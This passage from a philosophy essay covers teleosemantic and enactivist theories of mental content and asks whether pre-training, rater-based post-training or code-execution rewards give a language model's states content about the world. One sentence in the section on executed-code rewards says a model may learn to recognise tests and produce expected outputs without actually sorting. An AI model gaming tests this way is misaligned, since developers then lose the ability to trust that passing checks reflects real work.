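By this definition nothing can indicate falsely. But a state can have the function of indicating C and fail to do so, and Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. To explain why a state represents a distant thing rather than the nearer signals that lead to it, he appealed to learning. A dog may learn to recognise its owner by voice, footsteps and smell, and then by the sound of a new car. Because the list of signals can always grow, there is no fixed set that the dog's state could represent instead of the owner. The bacterium has only one way of detecting the water it needs and cannot learn another, so on this account its state has no determinate content. But animals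 seem to see some things correctly or incorrectly without having learned to. Dretske later gave up learning as a general requirement, but still thought it necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

On Karen Neander's theory, a sensory state represents the kind of cause that the system producing it has the function of responding to. The frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It cannot detect whether they are nutritious, and evolution cannot have selected it for a sensitivity it never had. On her view, the state therefore represents something small, dark and moving, and it is correct about a pellet, even though the frog wastes a snap. The state can still misrepresent, as when a frog with brain damage in the thalamus snaps at an experimenter's hand. Neander argues that the state does not represent the light that reaches the eye, because frogs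 evolved to respond to light as a means of responding to things, and not the other way round.

Nicholas Shea does not require a separate producer and consumer, which makes his theory easier to apply to highly interconnected systems such as brains. He requires that a system produce an outcome in response to a range of inputs and in varied conditions. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature does not. The outcome must also have a function, which it can get from natural selection, from learning, or from having helped the system itself persist. Shea also allows functions that come from design. The system must achieve the outcome using internal components whose relations to the world it can exploit. A component may correlate with something outside the system, or the relations among several components may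 mirror relations among things outside, as on a map.

### How the theory answers Searle

Teleosemanticists accept Searle's premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* quotes another passage in which Millikan says that a small, swift image on a toad's retina represents a bug, because it triggers a reflex that can do its job only if a bug is there. The same kind of image on a male hoverfly's retina represents a passing female. One can extend the example to whole systems. Two systems could go through the same states according to the same rules, yet their states could mean different things because one kind of system evolved to catch prey and the other to find mates. Someone who examined only the forms and rules would not discover this difference.

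The shapes and rules in Searle's room can be read equally well as chess moves or as stock-market predictions. On a teleosemantic view, the history of the states and their use can favour one reading. If a system has its states because they tracked share prices and someone traded successfully on them, then the states are about share prices, even if they could also be read as a legal game of chess.

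The disagreement is over his premise that programs are purely formal. An abstract program has no history of selection and so, on this theory, no content. A physical machine that runs the program does have a history, and some of its states may have functions. Whether they do depends on that history, and the fact that the machine computes does not rule out such functions.

Searle could object that evolution only leaves some things in existence and others not, and that only an observer would call this a function. But the claim that frogs have a certain neural state because it helped feed their ancestors is causal, and would be true even if there were no observers. Searle has a stronger objection about understanding. The bacterium's magnetic pull can be false even though the bacterium understands nothing about oxygen, so a theory of content does not by itself explain what the man in the Chinese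 room lacks.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance to form an exact physical double of him. This "Swampman" would greet Davidson's friends and talk about philosophy, and no one would notice the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the usual version of teleosemantics his brain states have no functions and he has no beliefs, desires or perceptions. Most people find this very hard to accept. In *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, Godfrey-Smith (1998) says such theories are controversial because they imply that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts.

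Millikan accepts the consequence and says that what looks like such a double's heart does not have the function of circulating blood. She compares the case to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even if they know how to use the word "gold". In the actual world, nothing nearly as complex and well fitted to survive has arisen without a history of selection. People are therefore right to treat complex organisation as a sign of purpose, but an invented case in which that sign is misleading does not show what purpose consists in.

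The comparison supports her less than it seems to. Chemists can tell fool's gold from gold because the two behave differently in some tests, whereas Swampman would behave just as Davidson would in every test. Knowing that he has no history would not help anyone predict his behaviour, but it would matter for explaining how such a well-organised brain came to exist and for saying what counts as a malfunction in it. People on Earth and Twin Earth also behave alike while their word "water" refers to different liquids, but both groups refer to something. It is harder to believe that Swampman refers to nothing.

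Consciousness makes Swampman a harder case for teleosemantics. If experience depends only on the present state of the body, Swampman can have a sensation of red. It presumably then seems to him that something is red, which looks like a state with content. Some teleosemanticists deny that experience depends only on the body's present state, and others say a conscious being can lack states with content.

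According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau replies instead that the theory is about what representation is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with beliefs would not refute it. Schulte objects that such a possibility conflicts with the aim of reducing representation to something else. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining functions without reference to history. He counts an effect as a trait's function if producing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. On Shea's theory, Swampman has no functions at first but could acquire them as his states helped keep him alive.

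### Fly, food or small dark thing?

The frog's state may represent a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor supposed that the flies in the frog's surroundings are the same objects as the small, dark, moving things. Snapping at flies is then as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and the history of selection seems to favour neither description. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls a theory indeterminate if it allows several contents where science and common sense expect only one.

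Even when these properties don't always go together, selection may not settle which of a trait's effects is its function. Neander imagines antelopes with altered haemoglobin that takes up more oxygen. This lets them reach higher ground with better summer pasture, which makes them healthier and more fertile. Selection favoured the altered haemoglobin because of this whole sequence. Papineau proposes taking the most immediate effect as the function specific to a part, so a heart is for pumping, although the pumping also delivers oxygen.

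Most current theories assign a single content, but they differ on which one. Millikan chooses food and Neander something small, dark and moving, while Manolo Martínez argues for something like "fly". Paul Pietroski invented a case to test such choices. A mutation lets creatures called kimu detect red. They enjoy the experience and climb a hill every morning to see red things, which happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, their state represents a place free of snorf, since that is what made the climb useful. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk up to it, and some might never have seen a snorf. Neander's theory gives the more natural answer, that their state represents red. Millikan replies that an animal must be able to represent properties that don't themselves affect its senses, since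 otherwise a tortoise could never represent something as food.

*Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (Millikan, 2021) grants that it is often vague what selection favoured, but calls such cases "local, not holistic". This is an advance on the view that relations among words determine meaning. Putnam's method could reassign the referents of all the words in a language at once, whereas every candidate meaning of the frog's state describes the thing in front of its tongue. Some vagueness about frogs may be harmless, since it is unclear whether the difference between flies and food affects anything in a frog's life. But people do distinguish flies from food, and a theory of human belief has to explain how.

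### Thoughts that never helped anyone survive

Christopher Peacocke and others have argued that teleosemantics cannot account for the contents of some thoughts and desires. People think about tomorrow, quarks and democracy, for example. Tomorrow has never caused a thought, and quarks are everywhere, so no ancestor can have benefited from detecting them in one place rather than another. Someone may also want to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, although no such desire has ever helped anyone survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this the most serious objection to teleosemantics, but notes that no naturalistic theory yet explains clearly how people think about such things.

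Millikan (2021), in *A Bet With Peacocke*, replies that even entirely new things, such as the octopus's pattern, can have functions that evolutionary history defines. Similarly, people may have evolved a mechanism for learning to recognise faces, and when a child uses it on her new teacher, the resulting state has the function of recognising that teacher, whom no ancestor met. Papineau could explain the desire about the iPhone by saying that simpler beliefs and desires first give the concepts of burying, telephones and trees their content, and a person can then combine those concepts in ways that were never useful.

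These replies show that a new or useless thought can still have content. They don't yet explain how the concept of a quark gets its content, because the octopus and the child both have the relevant thing in front of them. A full account would have to describe a learning mechanism that, when it works properly over years of studying physics, produces a concept of quarks rather than of something else that would make the same calculations come out right.

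### Selection or stakes

The standard version of the theory requires selection but not stakes. Millikan contrasts her definition of function with definitions that explain purpose by what tends to benefit some creature. On her definition, a state has its function because of what earlier states of its kind did, whether or not its present owner benefits. Natural selection does involve past stakes, since a trait spreads by helping ancestors survive and reproduce. But her definition also covers words, customs and screwdrivers. A word can have a function because speakers kept using it for some purpose, even though nothing can be good or bad for a word.

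Some other versions come closer to requiring that something be at stake for the system. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to an organism's goals, which include its survival. Shea counts a system's own persistence as only one of several sources of functions, and a function can come from learning even if the system would have persisted without it. If a theory like Shea's is right, a system's states could be true or false even if their truth made no difference to the system.

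## Whether training gives a model's states the function of representing the world

Training changes a language model's weights because of the effects those weights have. If this kind of history can create functions, as evolution did for the frog, then a state inside a chatbot might have the function of carrying information about kettles, and would be in error when it failed to do so. That depends on whether training resembles natural selection closely enough, and on whether training favoured the state for tracking kettles or only for tracking text about them.

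### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Natural selection requires a population whose members differ, so that successful variants can spread. Developers usually train a single network by gradient descent, which adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, so no networks compete or reproduce. Unlike mutations, these adjustments are not random, because the program calculates which way to move each weight.

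The philosopher of biology Justin Garson has a broader account of functions, which does not require reproduction. On his account, a trait's function is whatever it did that helped it reproduce more, or last longer, than others in a population. Connections between nerve cells do not reproduce, but a brain keeps some and loses others partly because of what they do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, cites Garson and Shea for the view that learning from feedback can create functions. It lists Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) among the works that apply this view to AI.

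Gradient descent doesn't fit Garson's account exactly, because he still requires a population, partly to exclude cases such as hard pebbles that outlast soft ones on a beach. We could treat the connections inside one network as the population, but training adjusts almost all of them at every step instead of keeping some and discarding others. We could also say that the present network competes with slightly different ones, but those networks never exist.

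Teleosemantics bases functions on history because history explains why something is there by what earlier things of its kind did. Gradient descent allows the same sort of explanation. If certain weights produce a state that helps the model predict "Paris", training strengthens them because they lower the loss, and the state is there later for that reason. Similarly, if a greyhound breeder could calculate which mutations would make her dogs faster, she would not need chance mutations or slower dogs for comparison, but her greyhounds' long legs would still be for running.

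It therefore seems reasonable to say that gradient descent can create functions, although someone who thinks functions require selection among actual competitors can reject this. Some post-training comes closer to meeting that requirement. The model writes several answers to the same question, and training strengthens whatever led to the better ones, much as an animal learns by trial and error. In either kind of training, some states will be by-products with no function, like the sound a heart makes.

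### One fact in two kinds of training

Suppose that after "The capital of France is", a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, "Lyon" 0.3 and "cheese" 0.1. It gets these probabilities from three scores, one for each token, and a higher score means a higher probability. If the training text continues with "Paris", the loss is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. The gradient shows how the loss would change if each score rose slightly. For each token, it is the probability minus 1 if the token is the one in the text, and the probability minus 0 otherwise:

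gradient = (0.6 − 1, 0.3 − 0, 0.1 − 0) = (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1)

The program changes the weights that produced the scores so that the score for "Paris" goes up and the scores for "Lyon" and "cheese" go down.

This calculation doesn't depend on France itself. If the text contained "Lyon" instead of "Paris", the gradient would be (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), and the program would raise the score for "Lyon". Training on false texts would make the model output "Lyon" just as effectively as training on true ones makes it output "Paris".

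In post-training, the model writes its own answer. Say it answers "Lyon" and receives a reward of 0, and the program compares this with a baseline of 0.5, the reward it would expect on average. A common method changes the scores in proportion to

(0 − 0.5) × (0 − 0.6, 1 − 0.3, 0 − 0.1) = (0.3, −0.35, 0.05)

The score for "Lyon" falls. The score for "cheese" rises slightly, because the reward shows only that "Lyon" was a bad answer, not which other answer was right. But if a rater believed that Lyon was the capital and gave the answer a reward of 1, these changes would be reversed.

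| Token | Text says "Paris" | Text says "Lyon" | Model says "Lyon", reward 0 | Model says "Lyon", reward 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| "Lyon" | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| "cheese" | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

The numbers give the direction and relative size of each change in score. The change depends on what a text contains in pre-training, and on someone or something having checked the answer in post-training.

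### Two conditions for being about the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that theories of content largely agree on two conditions for a state to be about something in the world:

- The state must carry information about that thing through some causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must use the state because it carries this information.
- Selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying the information, so that it counts as an error when the state fails to do so.

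They think models can meet the causal condition indirectly. Paris is the capital of France, so people write that it is, and training on that text affects the model's weights. The model's connection to Paris runs through other people, just as almost everyone's connection to Aristotle does.

The condition about function is harder to meet, because predicting the next token seems to concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that post-training might still create functions that concern the world and, more tentatively, that pre-training might too.

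### The route through post-training

When developers train a model on people's preferences, they often ask raters to prefer accurate answers. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, this favours internal states that carry information about the facts, and so gives those states the function of carrying it. A model may still invent facts quite often, but a state can have a function it often fails to perform, just as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs though most never do. Raters also commonly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmful, which also depends on more than language, since instructions for mending a kettle help only if they work.

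*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) similarly distinguishes pre-training, which makes a model more likely to write probable continuations, from training on human ratings, which tends to discourage unsuitable answers because of what they mean. *Are language models rational?* (2024) adds that a base model might have states that represent things without having beliefs. If post-training then favours some of those states because they help the model to be truthful, truth becomes part of their standard of correctness and they can become beliefs.

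Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has meaning. Base models could already write impressive text, and their performance first led people to ask about meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having meaningful states are separate matters. This seems right, at least within teleosemantics, which allows even a simple bacterium to have a false state.

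Another problem is that pre-training forms most of the states an assistant uses before post-training begins. Post-training could give an old state a new function by keeping it for a new reason, as evolution kept penguins' wings for swimming instead of flying. But it can do this only for states that affected the answers people rated. If no one rated an answer about the capital of Mongolia, it is unclear whether the model's state for that city has the function of tracking a fact, unless the state is part of a more general mechanism that post-training favoured.

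### The route through prediction

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about pre-training begins with efficiency. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so it is more efficient for a model to form states that track what the descriptions have in common than to memorise them all. For instance, one state recording that Paris is the French capital would help a model predict sentences about the French parliament, foreign embassies and the president's return from abroad. When such a state lowers the loss in many contexts, training strengthens it.

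Coelho Mollo and Millière support this with a mathematical link between prediction and compression. A program that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, because a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. In the example, "Paris" takes about 0.74 bits, and would take 0.15 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9. Lowering the loss is therefore the same task as compressing the text. They argue that when a text comes from a structured part of the world, the most efficient compression follows the causes that produced the text. The immediate function of a state may be to help predict tokens, but its ultimate function may be to track one of those causes.

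They claim this only for limited domains. Their main example is a network trained on records of the board game Othello, which seems to keep track of the pieces on the board. Othello suits the argument unusually well because the moves in a record determine where the pieces are. But a text that says Lyon is the capital of France doesn't make it the capital. Success with Othello is therefore weak evidence that prediction gives a model's states the function of tracking the capital of France.

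Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can set a task about the world. For example, a user might list some colour words with their numerical codes and ask for the code of another colour. The model often works out the task from the examples, and they think it selects helpful states in doing so. But the model's weights don't change during the conversation, so training doesn't strengthen or keep those states because they helped. This looks more like the model using an ability it already has than its states acquiring a function.

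Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that training a model to predict words could not give its states the function of representing the world, because prediction concerns only the relations among words. Grindrod reports that Butlin has since modified his view, but defends the earlier position. He imagines a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression refers to anything. A model trained on this language would probably learn to predict it well, even though the model's states would have nothing to represent.

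Grindrod's example shows that learning to predict is not enough to give states a function concerning the world. Learning to predict English might still give them one, because teleosemantics makes functions depend on actual history, and writers of English have used the word "Paris" partly because of Paris. Anyone who argues that pre-training gives states such a function still has to explain why training favoured a state for tracking the city rather than the word.

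### Statistics and human beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts the teleosemantic account for the sake of argument and uses it against both routes. It concludes that states in a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, or facts about which expressions appear together. Fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, redirects those states towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and in their judgements of the model's outputs. The paper concludes that the states don't represent the world those beliefs are about in either case.

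Papineau's rule for content strongly supports the claim about pre-training. By this rule, a state represents the condition that ensures that the behaviour it leads to achieves its end. Here the behaviour is giving "Paris" a high probability, and the end is a low loss. The condition that ensures a low loss is that the next token in the text is "Paris", regardless of what is true of France.

A defender can reply that text is only the means by which a model tracks the world, as light is only the means by which a frog finds food. But a frog misled by light went hungry, so evolution favoured responses to light only insofar as they led to food. The crucial difference is that pre-training counts agreement with the text as success even when the text is wrong, so a model lowers its loss by following a false text about France.

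Still, "co-occurrence statistics" may be too narrow a description of what prediction favours. A state that tracks who has the key may help a model predict the rest of a detective story. Success then depends on the situation in the story, not only on which words appear near each other, even though no real key need exist. Such a state might have the function of tracking what is true according to a text, or what its author believes. This would soften the paper's claim about pre-training, but would not make the state about actual keys.

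A similar argument supports the claim about fine-tuning. A rater who wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the model a high reward for "Sydney" and a low one for "Canberra". An answer gets a high reward if the rater believes it, whether or not it is true. Developers can tell raters to look things up, which will make their beliefs true more often, but the reward still depends on what the raters believe after looking.

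Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to Coelho Mollo and Millière on similar grounds. Teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals without language, whose states evolved to help them feed, flee and so on. He argues that it explains much less when a system is selected for producing adequate language, because the model's history of selection is then connected to the world through the human raters.

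This objection may rule out too much, because it could also apply to what people learn from teachers. A teacher may mark a girl's answer right because he believes that Paris is the capital of France, but her belief is still about Paris, not about her teacher's beliefs. However, her belief also guides what she does outside the classroom. If she goes to Paris to find the French parliament, she will succeed whatever her teacher thought. A model that learned only from approval has no such further successes in its history. The comparison therefore shows that a system can learn from other people and have states about the world, but it does not show that learning from their approval is enough.

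It is also unclear whether meaning that comes from ratings would be original. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that an account of basic content must not appeal to states that already have meaning, or it would be circular. But a rater has to understand the model's answer to judge it, so the process relies on such states from the start. They could reply that the ban on circularity applies to explaining how meaning first arose, long before there were raters. Once training is over, a model's state would keep its function even if no one interpreted it again. In that sense its meaning would be original, although it would have depended on interpreters to arise, as much of what children learn does.

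I think the argument from human beliefs succeeds against the usual case for the post-training route, in which a person's approval is the only check. But it doesn't show that models lack content altogether, because people's beliefs are also facts about the world, and a state whose function is to track those beliefs could misrepresent them.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can understand without having states directed at the world, so it does not treat its conclusion as settling whether LLMs understand.

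### Rewards that do not depend on a rater's belief

Some rewards come from running a program or using a tool, without a rater. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't discuss executed code, but they do discuss robots. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps and a robot carries them out. The model gets no further training on whether the robot succeeds, so they hold that the robot's body adds nothing to what the model's states are about. Other systems, such as RT-2, are trained further to turn images and instructions into successful movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this plausibly gives the systems' states new functions tied to physical success.

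The same reasoning suggests that the argument about human beliefs applies only partly to rewards from executed code. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't make this claim; it is an inference from how the training works. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts lists. A checker runs the program on the list 3, 1, 2 and gives a reward of 1 if the result is 1, 2, 3. If the program crashes, the reward is 0, even if every programmer who read it was sure it would work. Training then favours states that track what the program will actually do.

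People's beliefs still affect training through the tests. If the person who wrote a test made a mistake, the checker will reward the wrong program. A model may also learn to recognise the tests and produce the expected results without sorting anything, in which case the states responsible would have the function of tracking the tests. The checks also avoid dependence on people's beliefs only for what they cover, so states that training favoured for tracking how programs run do not thereby have the function of tracking capitals or kettles.

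To train a state to represent kettles, the developers would need a reward that depended on kettles. They could have the model predict a kettle's temperature from a description of how long it has been on the stove, and reward it when the prediction matches a thermometer's reading. It would remain unclear whether the state represented the kettle's temperature or the thermometer's reading, but neither is a human belief. The frog's case is similarly unclear, since its state might represent food or a small dark thing. Giving a thermometer reading to a model that has already been trained, as in the earlier example of the agent, would not create such a function, because nothing in the model's training would have depended on the reading.

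### The same weights with different histories

If functions come from training, two models with identical weights can differ in what their states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. It would give the same answers as the trained model, but they hold that its states would have no content, because nothing in its history makes some answers successes and others failures. Even brief further training could begin to supply the missing functions.

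They also consider a model that goes through only pre-training but happens to end up with the same weights as a model that also went through post-training. Its states could have whatever content pre-training provides, but not the content that the other model's states get from post-training. People who find it hard to accept that Swampman lacks beliefs will find this hard to accept too. These cases matter little in practice, because the models people use are copies of trained ones. A copy has its weights because the original had them, so it can inherit their functions as a heart inherits its function from earlier hearts.

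### Functions from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that the functions that matter in AI systems come from people's intentions. It replaces etiological functions, which come from a thing's causal history, with "deployment functions". A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

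One difficulty is that engineers don't know what most parts of a neural network do, so they can hardly intend the parts to do those things. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater. Minerals in the concrete form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know about these plates, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea, so the paper holds that forming the plates was a function of the minerals. Similarly, a company may deploy a chatbot to answer factual questions. If one of the chatbot's states helps it do this by carrying information about the capital of France, then carrying that information is the state's function, and the state misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

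Basing functions on deployment avoids the problem of what training favoured. The chatbot's task is to answer factual questions, even if it learned by predicting text or pleasing raters. A Swamp LLM would acquire the same functions as soon as someone put it to the same use. The paper also argues that deployment functions suit researchers who study the insides of models, because these researchers usually want to know how a component contributes to the model's current use.

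The resulting meaning is derived, because it depends on what people design the system for or use it to do. As with Dennett and Haugeland's drinks machine, what counts as a mistake can change while the mechanism stays the same. If a novelist used the chatbot to invent an alternative history in which Lyon is the capital of France, a state that kept producing "Paris" would be failing at its task. Nobody needs to interpret the state itself, but its function still comes from people. Deployment functions may therefore be very useful for finding and correcting a model's errors, but they do not answer Harnad's question about meaning that does not depend on people.

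Theories based on design can also disagree about what the design is for. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant considers the view that norms of appropriate use settle what a model represents. On this view, a map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when someone uses it to navigate Brussels, because that is a misuse. Ruyant points out that developers filter the training texts by quality, exclude those with certain words, and then train the model towards answers that people rate well. He concludes that a language model represents a class of "appropriate" texts constructed by its makers and does not directly represent the world. He also regards talking to a chatbot as taking part in a fiction.

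The human decision to train a model's weights does not make the resulting functions derived, because, unlike deployment functions, they do not depend on anyone's continuing intentions. Similarly, breeders chose which sheepdogs to breed, but a sheepdog's perception of a sheep does not depend on what the breeders thought. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a forum post, traces the chain from the model back to the training algorithm, the person who designed it, and evolution, but does not treat this chain as a necessary part of the theory.

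### The function of a model's words

Grindrod thinks philosophers have been applying the wrong part of Millikan's theory. They ask whether a model's internal states have meaning, when people mainly want to know whether it uses words meaningfully. On Millikan's account, a word or a type of sentence survives because speakers and hearers both gain from using it in a regular way, and she calls its effect on this cooperation a stabilising function. Sentences that state facts, for example, have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, even when a hearer doesn't believe them.

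What a particular use of a word means then depends on the earlier uses it descends from, not on what is in the speaker's mind. Grindrod argues that the function of the word "Paris" helps explain why a language model writes it, because the model learned from a vast record of people using the word for a purpose, and that purpose affected where the word appeared in the record. The word's function does not help explain the marks left by an ant that happens to trace "Paris" in the sand. Grindrod also contrasts the language model with a program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one, which probably picks up too little about why people use words.

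The contrast between the simple program and the language model is less sharp than Grindrod needs it to be. Even the simple program prints "Paris" after certain words because people used it there to talk about the city, so the word's function helps explain that program's output too. The language model differs in degree, having captured more of the word's use. Grindrod allows that the function explains a model's use of a word differently from a person's. A person usually keeps using a word because hearers respond to it. Post-training narrows the gap a little, since a model then keeps some ways of using words partly because people responded well to them.

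Grindrod also draws on the philosopher Gareth Evans, who distinguished producers from consumers of a name. Producers have dealings with the thing named and can add information about it, whereas consumers rely on information from producers. Everyone alive today is only a consumer of the name "Aristotle" but still uses it to refer to him. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use.

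Grindrod holds that a model's use of words is meaningful in more than a derivative sense, because the model takes part in the linguistic practice as an ordinary speaker does. In the terms used here, the meaning of its words is derived, because it comes from people's use of them, but the same is true of the word "Paris" when a person says it. The person, however, is usually expressing a belief of her own about the city, and Grindrod's argument does not require the model to have such a belief. His view that a language model's sentences are meaningful is therefore consistent with his view that the distributional system at its core does not meet teleosemantic conditions for mental content.

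## Enactivism: meaning from having something at stake

In teleosemantics, a state can be false even if the error makes no difference to the system that has it. Enactivists object that meaning begins with things mattering to the system itself. An animal that mistakes poison for food may die, so the difference matters to the animal and not only to someone describing it. On this view, a system with nothing to lose has no meaning of its own, however well it writes.

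*Beyond Disintegration* (Stendera, 2022) traces enactivism to the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who wanted to define life. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch extended these ideas to perception and thought. In 2007, Thompson argued for a "deep continuity of life and mind", meaning that the two have the same basic organisation.

### Living things make themselves

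A cell exists only as long as it keeps breaking down and replacing its molecules, whereas a kettle lasts because its metal lasts. In 1966 the philosopher Hans Jonas called the condition of living things "needful freedom". An organism is free in that it isn't tied to any particular matter, but it must always get more matter from its surroundings. Jonas thought that concern first arises with this need, because whether an organism continues to exist depends on what it does.

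Maturana and Varela called the process autopoiesis, or self-production. A cell's metabolism makes the cell's components, including a membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals together so that metabolism can continue. A kettle factory, by contrast, makes kettles rather than its own parts. Maturana and Varela also distinguished a system's organisation (the relations among its parts that make it the kind of thing it is) from its structure (the parts it has at a given time). A cell can replace nearly all its molecules and keep its organisation, but it disintegrates if that organisation breaks down.

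Searle argued that something is a computer only if someone treats its states as symbols. A cell does not need an observer to be a cell, because it makes its own boundary.

A self-producing system is also precarious: it will cease to exist unless its own activity keeps it going. A candle flame is precarious because its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if this stops. A stone is not, since it lasts without doing anything. But even a flame does nothing to get more wax when it is running out.

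### Why staying alive is not enough

Self-production is all or nothing. Suppose a cell dies if its store of energy falls to 20 units, and uses up one unit a minute. If E is its energy, then

alive if E > 20; dead if E ≤ 20

One such cell has 90 units and another has 25. Both are producing themselves, so both are alive by Maturana and Varela's definition, which doesn't distinguish between them. The second cell has five minutes left, but self-production alone doesn't make its condition worse than the first cell's, or make finding sugar better for it than finding none.

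Enactivists want a standard that belongs to the cell, so an observer's comparison showing that the second cell is in danger is not enough. Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that a system with a mind must also be adaptive. As Stendera explains, it must track whether it is doing better or worse at meeting its needs, and adjust accordingly. An adaptive cell would respond differently when E was falling towards 20 than when E was rising, and would act to reverse a fall before E reached the limit. If it starts to search for food at 25 units, the difference between better and worse is part of how the cell works. A cell that carries on as before and dies five minutes later is just as alive until then, but it is not adaptive.

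### How sugar becomes food

The standard example is a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient, towards water with more sugar in it. *Escherichia coli* swims roughly straight for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. It compares the sugar concentration around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often while the concentration is rising. Its runs towards higher concentrations are therefore longer than the others, so it gradually moves that way.

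A sugar molecule has the same chemical structure whether or not bacteria exist, but it is food only in relation to something that can use it and would die without it. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain that a cell's self-production determines which chemicals are good for it, because they help to maintain it, and which are bad, because they damage its membrane or metabolism. When an organism treats its surroundings as good or bad in this way, enactivists call it sense-making. *The Embodied Mind* describes cognition as bringing forth a world. This means that an organism's surroundings contain nutrients, poisons and obstacles only in relation to its needs and abilities, not that a bacterium creates the sugar. Such relations are objective facts, like the fact that chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

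The example is complicated by the fact that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it cannot use as food, because its receptors respond to the molecules themselves and not to their effect on its metabolism. In those cases, the link between sensing and need seems to come from evolution, which favoured receptors that usually led to food. An enactivist who relies on that history moves closer to teleosemantics. They could instead choose a better example, since some bacteria do respond to changes in their own energy supply.

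The two theories also differ on Swampman, whose states have no functions in standard teleosemantics because he has no history. On the enactivist account, norms come from how a body is organised now. Swampman would starve without food and would go looking for it, so food would have meaning for him from the start. This fits most people's judgement of the case better.

### Three conditions for agency

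In 2009 Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde drew on these ideas to define agency. They compared definitions from fields such as robotics and psychology, and found a common core: an agent is a system that does something by itself according to some goals or norms. They set out three conditions, which they held to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
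- **Asymmetry in the interaction.** The system is the source of its action, because it regulates its own relation to its surroundings.
- **Normativity.** It does so according to norms that come from the conditions of its own survival.

The bacterium meets all three conditions. It makes itself, it changes its position relative to the sugar, and its need for sugar makes the move a good one. Barandiaran and Almendros illustrate asymmetry with a patient in hospital. A nurse's care may be what the patient needs, so it accords with the patient's norms, but the nurse is the source of it. Similarly, a person acts when she reaches for a bicycle but not when the wind pushes her towards it.

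People also act on goals that do nothing for their survival, or even threaten it, as someone on hunger strike does. To allow for this, Barandiaran and Almendros hold that a person's habits form a further self-sustaining network. A habit lasts because the person keeps exercising it, and the whole network makes up an identity that she acts to preserve. They give the example of a philosopher who struggles to write a sentence correctly because being a philosopher is part of who he is. Without some such extension, the theory could explain little about most human action. But the extension weakens the theory's connection with metabolism. If habits can be a source of norms, it is no longer obvious that only a living body could have norms of its own.

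### From cells to conversation

Enactivists use the verb "languaging" for language because they think of it as something people do together. Some acts need two people. A mother can hold out a toy, but she has not given it to her child until the child takes it. A question similarly invites an answer. Two people can also get caught in a pattern that neither wants, as when they meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side. To get past each other, they have to adjust together, and enactivists think language developed as a way of making such adjustments.

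*Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) argues that an utterance is incomplete because it depends on someone else's response and because it resolves one tension while creating others. For example, a job applicant who explains why she left her last job may satisfy the interviewer on that point but raise a doubt about how she gets on with colleagues. She handles this new tension partly through her tone, her pauses and what she leaves unsaid.

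The applicant risks embarrassment or losing the job, while the bacterium risks death. Birhane and McGann use "precariousness" for the tendency of a self-sustaining process to fall apart, whether it is a body, a skilled action or a conversation. They use "precarity" for a person's vulnerability to injustice, exploitation or injury through taking part in social life. They say the two overlap but leave the details to further work. Those details matter to the theory because a conversation can break down without harming anyone in it. A cell must sustain itself to have norms, but this does not yet show that a speaker must have something at stake for her words to have meaning.

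### Is mattering to a cell enough for reference or truth?

Even if sugar matters to a bacterium, it does not follow that anything in the bacterium refers to sugar. Radiation can kill a cell that cannot detect it, so something can be bad for a system that has no states about it. Enactivists can exclude this case because sense-making requires a response, and the cell does not respond. But swimming towards sugar is only good or bad for the bacterium, not true or false as a belief about sugar would be. People can also refer to galaxies that make no difference to their survival.

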